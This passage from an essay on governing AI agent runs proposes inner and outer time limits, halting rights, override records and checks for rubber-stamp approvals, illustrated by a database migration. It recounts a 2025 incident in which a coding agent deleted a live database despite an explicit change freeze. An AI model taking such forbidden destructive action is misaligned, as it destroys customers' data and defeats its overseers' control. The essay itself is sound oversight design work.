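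Using different models helps, but perhaps not enough. Ghanem cites a preprint in which a majority vote among five models produced less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently. A company can measure this overlap in failures by comparing how often a checker misses the agent's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources.

Stopping a run needs fewer safeguards than extending one. Shavit and colleagues suggest that several parties, including the deployer and the data centre operator, should be able to halt an agent. A second AI could also have this power, since a mistaken halt usually does less harm than a mistaken extension. For the migration, it would be sensible for the engineer to request an extension, the duty manager to decide, and the safety officer to review the decision the next day.

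### Blame without control

Naming one person exposes that person to unfair blame. Suppose the duty manager has 90 seconds to decide, sees only a dollar figure and expects trouble if he refuses. If he signs and the agent then destroys customer records, the company can blame him, although he had very little control. Shavit and colleagues warn that blame can fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. They cite Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a machine's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

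This is a serious objection to naming someone as a formality, but a much weaker one if the person has real control. Ghanem argues that an approver without the necessary competence, information and time does not count as oversight. If the company failed to provide these, most of the responsibility should move to whoever designed the procedure. The override record can protect the duty manager by showing what he saw and how long he had to decide.

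Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The platform's chief executive said publicly that this "should never be possible", and the company separated test data from live data and improved its ability to undo changes. That was a better response than blaming whoever had declared the freeze, because the freeze was only an instruction and that person had no way to enforce it.

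### An inner limit and an outer limit

A combined design would give each run two limits. At the inner limit, the agent stops unless an accountable person has extended the run for a stated time. Nobody in the company, including its directors, can lift the outer limit while it applies. The agent stops safely whichever limit ends the run.

This design combines ideas from the cases and is not an established standard. I know of no test of the whole design on AI agents. The inner limit is based partly on nuclear waivers and the release of blocked trades. The outer limit resembles the two-hour maximum on a pilot's extensions before takeoff.

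The outer limit has to include the time needed to stop. If the outer limit is *O* hours, the inner limit is *I* and a safe stop takes up to *s*, extensions can add at most *O* − *I* − *s* hours in total. Both limits should apply to the task and all its agents.

An agent must not be able to raise either limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent may propose changes, but ordinary software checks each proposal against a fixed specification. Changing the specification requires separate authorisation. The prototype enforces limits on cost and run time and pauses for human review where the specification requires it. In the 150 test runs, however, a script approved every request for review, so the tests did not measure how well people would decide.

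It is harder to stop the company's own staff from lifting the outer limit, because a director could order an engineer to change the specification. Someone outside the company therefore has to enforce the limit. A cloud supplier could do so under a contract that applies any increase only to runs starting at least a week later. But suppliers earn money from longer runs, so a regulator might have to set or inspect the outer limit for dangerous work.

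The failing disks are a hard case for this design because the outer limit could stop the agent while records were still at risk. The limit applies only to the agent, so the engineers could still copy the remaining records themselves with ordinary software, though more slowly. If no person or simpler system could take over in time, the company should not give the job to an agent that has to stop.

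The outer limit also applies only to agents that the company controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that cross organisational boundaries. The migration is the first kind, which is simpler. If a purchasing agent had placed orders with other firms' agents, stopping it would not stop those agents, so a safe stop would also have to cancel or confirm the orders.

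### The migration at 04:30

Suppose the company tries the migration again under these rules. The agent starts at 22:00, and customers still need the service at 06:00. Switching to the new database or reopening the old one takes up to 30 minutes. The company sets the outer limit at eight hours and the inner limit at six and a half. With 30 minutes reserved for switching or reopening, extensions can total at most one hour.

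This time the software does not allow helpers. The agent copies 1.2 million records by 01:00, repairs rejected dates until 03:15, and then resumes copying at 400,000 records an hour. By 04:15 it has copied 1.6 million of the two million records. It needs another hour, but the inner limit expires in 15 minutes.

The engineer asks for 45 more minutes. The duty manager looks at a sample of repaired dates before he opens the agent's summary, so that the summary doesn't shape his judgement. He agrees at 04:27, and the record eventually looks like this:

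| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and start | Customer database migration, Tuesday 22:00 |
| Limits | Inner: 04:30. Outer: safe stop begins by 05:30 and ends by 06:00 |
| Request | Priya Nair, engineer on call, 04:15 |
| Circumstances | 400,000 records left after a delay for rejected dates |
| Need | Another attempt would lock customers' records for a second night |
| Effect of refusal | Old database reopens by about 05:00, with no loss of data |
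| Evidence | All 160 finished batches passed the software's checks. Manager compared 20 repaired dates with the originals |
| Extension | 45 minutes, to 05:15, for one agent and up to $15 |
| Conditions, enforced by software | No helpers and no deletions. Extension ends if a batch fails its check |
| Safe stop | Took 24 minutes in Monday's test |
| Earlier overrides for this task | One, also because of rejected dates |
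| Decision | Approved by Tomasz Lis, duty manager, 04:27, after 12 minutes' review |
| Outcome | More dates rejected at 05:00. Second extension refused at 05:15. Old database open at 05:39 |
| Next-day review | Safety officer requires a test of every date on a copy before another attempt |

The second request is harder. At 05:15, only 100,000 records remain, and the agent has 15 minutes before the outer limit forces a stop. Copying them would take all 15 minutes, and the agent still has to repair the dates, so the duty manager refuses. The engineer may be annoyed to stop with 95% of the work done, but customers have their service on time. If the manager had agreed, the software would still have begun the safe stop at 05:30.

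The need recorded here is only moderate. A nuclear plant could not grant a waiver for this reason, because nobody's safety depends on finishing the migration. A company may accept a weaker reason for a database than a plant would for a reactor, but it should decide which reasons are acceptable before the migration starts.

### Signs of abuse

The override rate is the number of runs extended divided by the number that reach the inner limit. If 30 runs reach the limit in a month and managers extend 27, the rate is 90%. A rate that high may mean that managers are approving requests without reviewing them, or that the limit is too short for sound work. To find out which, the safety officer would have to compare a random sample of the override records with the logs.

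A low rate can also mislead, because it will fall if the company raises the inner limit or if engineers restart runs just before the limit. The safety officer should also track total agent-hours per task and the number of runs that stop and restart within, say, an hour.

Overrides that share a cause are easier to interpret. Both of the migration's overrides followed rejected dates, so the company should fix the dates before debating the limit. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 313 of the 326 repeat violations by employees who got no email involved the same patient as the first violation. Dealing promptly with the first violation would probably have prevented many of the repeats.

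A manager who never refuses a request may not be evaluating them, but a short run of approvals is weak evidence of this. Suppose one request in 20 deserves refusal. The chance that none of ten requests deserves it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so ten approvals in a row are unremarkable. For 60 requests the chance is below 5%, and the safety officer should look more closely. The company shouldn't set a target for refusals, because managers could meet it by rejecting harmless requests.

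Companies can also check how long a manager spends on each request. If a proper review takes about ten minutes and the median decision takes 20 seconds, the manager is almost certainly not reading the evidence. Ghanem recommends comparing review times with the time available, and timing halts in regular drills. If a safe stop that took 24 minutes in testing now takes 50, the company has to make the inner limit earlier or the outer one later, because a stop that begins at 05:30 would no longer finish by 06:00.
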